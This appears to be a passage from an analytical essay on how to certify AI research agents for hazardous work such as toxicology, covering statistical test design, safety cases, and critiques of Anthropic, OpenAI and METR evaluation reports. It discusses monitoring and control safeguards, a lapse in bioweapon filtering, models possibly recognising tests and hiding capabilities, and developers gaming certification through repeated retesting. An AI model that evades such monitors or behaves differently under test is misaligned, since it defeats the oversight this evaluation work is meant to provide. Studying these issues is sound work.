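Naming toxicology is better than leaving it off the list, because a toxicology laboratory that saw pharmacology among the tested domains might assume that its own work was close enough. The bound for concealed requests also matters to a buyer, since most hazardous requests from registered staff may be concealed. After 60 items with no failures, that bound is 4.9% even if the items are independent.

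The six-month limit is a judgement. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, concluded in a progress report that repeated assessments of a company are much more promising for judging misalignment risk than a single assessment when a model is released. The same reasoning applies equally to a research agent whose tools and instructions change every few weeks. If a laboratory rewrites the system prompt, the certificate ends, and the developer should say so in the sales contract.

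### Extending it to toxicology in stages

In the first stage, a toxicologist employed by the laboratory approves every reply before the user sees it and every robot run before it starts. Real hazardous requests are too rare to give a useful count, so trusted staff plant different ones among ordinary projects. Before the first request, the developer writes down how many will be planted, what counts as a failure and who will judge.

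The simplest rule requires 149 requests without a failure, but it can reject good agents. An agent that fails on only 1 in 500 requests has a 26% chance of failing at least once and being rejected.

A two-step rule treats such agents better:

- If the agent passes the first 183 requests, it moves to the second stage.
- If it fails exactly one of them, it must pass another 65 without a failure.
- With any other result, the trial ends and toxicology stays excluded.

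An agent that fails on 1 in 50 requests has a 5.0% chance of passing, about the same as under the simple rule. An agent that fails on 1 in 500 now passes 92% of the time instead of 74%. This improvement requires at least 34 more requests, which seems well worthwhile.

A critical error, such as a workable protocol for poisoning a water supply, ends the trial whatever the count.

In the second stage, the toxicologist reviews a random fifth of the replies, plus every reply that mentions a poison on an agreed list. The staff keep planting ten requests a month, and any failure brings back full review. If an unnoticed change in the underlying model raised the failure rate to 10%, this rule would have a 96% chance of catching it within three months. It would also send the good agent back to full review about once every four years, which is tolerable.

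### Why the developer must fix the number beforehand

Without a written rule, the developer could extend its test after each failure, from 149 requests to 236 and then to 313, which would give a bad agent three chances to pass.

An agent whose true failure rate is 1 in 50 has a 4.9% chance of passing at the first check, a 2.6% chance of failing there and passing at the second, and a 1.8% chance of passing only at the third. The total is 9.3%, nearly twice the advertised error rate. If the developer kept extending the test in the same way without limit, this agent would be certain to pass eventually, because every long series of results contains lucky stretches and the developer would stop in one of them.

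Retesting new versions has the same effect. Suppose a developer submits ten slightly different versions of its agent, each of which fails on 1 in 50 requests, and tests each on a fresh set of 149 requests. There is a 40% chance that at least one version passes. The buyer sees a single clean result and cannot know about the other nine versions, so the certificate has a line for the number of attempts.

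The 95% in the certificate describes how often the procedure approves bad agents, so it depends on the rule for when to stop testing. Some statisticians would object that the reason for stopping is irrelevant, because on a Bayesian view two failures in 313 requests support the same conclusion whether or not the developer planned to stop there. That is correct for an assessor who has a defensible prior and sees every result. But a developer that reported only its best version would mislead a Bayesian assessor too.

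Stopping a trial early because of bad results is harmless in this respect. The laboratory's safety officer can look at the results every day, as long as the officer stops the trial early only to reject the agent.

### Benchmark results within a safety case

A benchmark result alone should not be enough to let an agent work with poisons. The usual way to combine different kinds of evidence is a safety case, which Stelling and colleagues define as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. They distinguish three common arguments for frontier AI: that the model lacks dangerous capabilities (inability), that safeguards prevent harm even if the model has those capabilities (control), and that the model is unlikely to attempt harmful actions (alignment).

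Capability tests such as WMDP are evidence for the first argument. Behaviour tests fit best under the third, although the user is usually the one attempting the harm. Neither kind of test supports a control argument, which needs evidence about the safeguards.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how a developer can lay out such a case. The part on misalignment has eight numbered claims, which makes it much easier for a critic to point to the one that fails. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and Claim 5 is that catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment is likely to be mitigated. Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient, which is like claiming that a test plan has no missing cells. The report also lists limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

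For toxicology, the developer has no benchmark evidence at first, so the certificate must rely almost entirely on the control argument. If the agent fails on 40% of hazardous requests, the worst case used earlier, the reviewers must miss no more than 1 in 20 unsafe replies to bring the combined failure rate down to 1 in 50. The developer can test this by checking that the reviewers catch all of 59 unsafe replies. This takes fewer tests than clearing the agent itself, which would require 149 requests without a failure.

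The reviewers' task is hard because unsafe replies are rare. If one request in a thousand is hazardous, 20 hazardous requests a year come with about 20,000 ordinary ones, and the reviewers have to find eight unsafe replies among all of them. Reviewers who go months without seeing one will probably start approving replies without checking them carefully. Planted requests help keep them alert. Review also has to happen before the user reads the reply, because a toxicologist who approves only robot runs can't stop a poisoner from copying a recipe off the screen.

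Access limits, by contrast, apply however the agent behaves. Registration reduces the number of malicious users and makes the remaining ones easier to trace. A short list of permitted reagents stops the robot from making most poisons, though a user could take the protocol elsewhere. Monitoring can cover projects spread over many sessions, which the certificate does not. It works well against harm that develops slowly but is nearly useless once a user has taken a complete recipe elsewhere.

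Someone also has to check that each safeguard is switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure in the August report that the classifiers meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. However well those classifiers performed in tests, they could not block anything in that traffic. A safety case therefore needs evidence that a filter runs on every request, in addition to evidence that it catches, say, 99% of dangerous ones.

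OpenAI similarly combines fixed tests, observation of real use and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour, because each method has different weaknesses. It describes how well such measurements generalise to unfamiliar situations as a central research question, so a developer should not expect the combination to establish how an agent will behave in a seventh domain.

### How published claims fare

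Reed and colleagues checked three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts usually scored each evaluation independently, and all three authors settled disagreements. The companies could object before publication.

Reed and colleagues found that 16 of 23 criteria were each at least partly met by at least one report, but no single evaluation met nearly that many. The best evaluation in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the best for Opus 4 met 11 of 23, and the best for Gemini met 5 of 19. The reports also omitted different information. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while the other two companies gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

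All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. None included an example question, a full account of how the evaluators drew out the model's abilities, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have overturned the conclusion. The missing example matters most for private tests. Anthropic reported results on 33 bioweapons questions that outsiders cannot see, so readers cannot tell whether the questions test factual knowledge or planning. With 33 questions, a score near 50% would also have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way.

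Three reports from one season are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues chose companies that were already among the most open. They also had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

The law requires something broader than a benchmark report. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria for risk management. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish such frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. It is unclear what would count as a violation, and a framework that commits a company only to what it considers "appropriate" would be hard to violate. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 published frameworks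 against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

Outside reviewers can examine more than a checklist covers. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. The first of its three reviews from 2026 assessed Anthropic's February claim that there was very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any domain. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported that claim.

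By August Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from very low to low. In a METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with "low" as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

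The argument that a model is safe because it cannot do much damage weakens with each more capable successor, so the successor needs a different argument. A toxicology laboratory reading a certificate should therefore ask whether the developer expects the agent to be safe because it refuses harmful requests or because it is still bad at toxicology.

The terms of that review also limit how much it should reassure anyone. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the text, though it did neither. The reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) has since announced employee-like access for a METR team. It also sets out what evaluators need, including expertise in how evaluations go wrong and no equity in the company they evaluate.

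METR had much better access for its next review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both findings can be true, because models should cross a warning threshold before they become dangerous. But a threshold is of little use if the company and its reviewers cannot agree on whether a model has crossed it.

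A similar complaint applies to Anthropic's biological tests of Mythos 5.2. thezvi agrees with the decision not to trigger the next biology threshold, but asks what higher number would have triggered it. The participating teams also reported operational problems partly caused by the software around the model, so their results may understate what the model could do with better tools.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that it is too early to talk of auditing AI companies, because they do not make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. The worry seems right for Cotra's subject, the loss of control over AI, which researchers have no settled methods of measuring. A claim about how often one agent gives usable help with poisoning is far narrower, and an auditor could check it today if the developer wrote it down properly.

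### An audit of o3's virology score

*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends asking of any AI safety evaluation what the evaluators actually measured and what claims that supports. The o3 report is a good case for practice because later tests show how one of its results held up.

OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, so o3 appears to be no better than o1 at troubleshooting virology experiments. For a capability test, this lack of improvement is reassuring.

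**Scoring.** This step is sound. OpenAI used a multiple-choice version in which the model picks one answer, so a program can mark the answers against a key, and nothing suggests that the marks were wrong.

**Generalisation.** The two models might not tie on other questions of the same kind, and the o3 report gives no confidence interval for this test. If the test had about 300 questions, the margin of error on the difference between the two scores would be roughly eight points either way, or somewhat less because both models answered the same questions. o3 could therefore be several points better despite the tie. The inference from this test to similar questions is the first that lacks support. OpenAI could easily have fixed it by publishing the interval and claiming only that any difference was probably smaller than eight points.

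**Extrapolation.** The tie between o3 and o1 on single-answer questions may not mean they are equally skilled at troubleshooting. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, which requires identifying every correct option, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores in the easier format may have reached a ceiling. The early version also used slightly different questions, and a nine-point gap is only just outside the margin of error, so the format may not be the whole explanation. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommendation, which came out after OpenAI's report, but it could have warned readers that the easier format might hide a difference, as it did when it changed the format of another benchmark, ProtocolQA.

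The report gives no concrete conditions under which its conclusion about o3's capabilities would have changed. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI, had it seen the nine-point gap before release, would have adopted stricter safeguards or released o3 the same way with a different number in the table.
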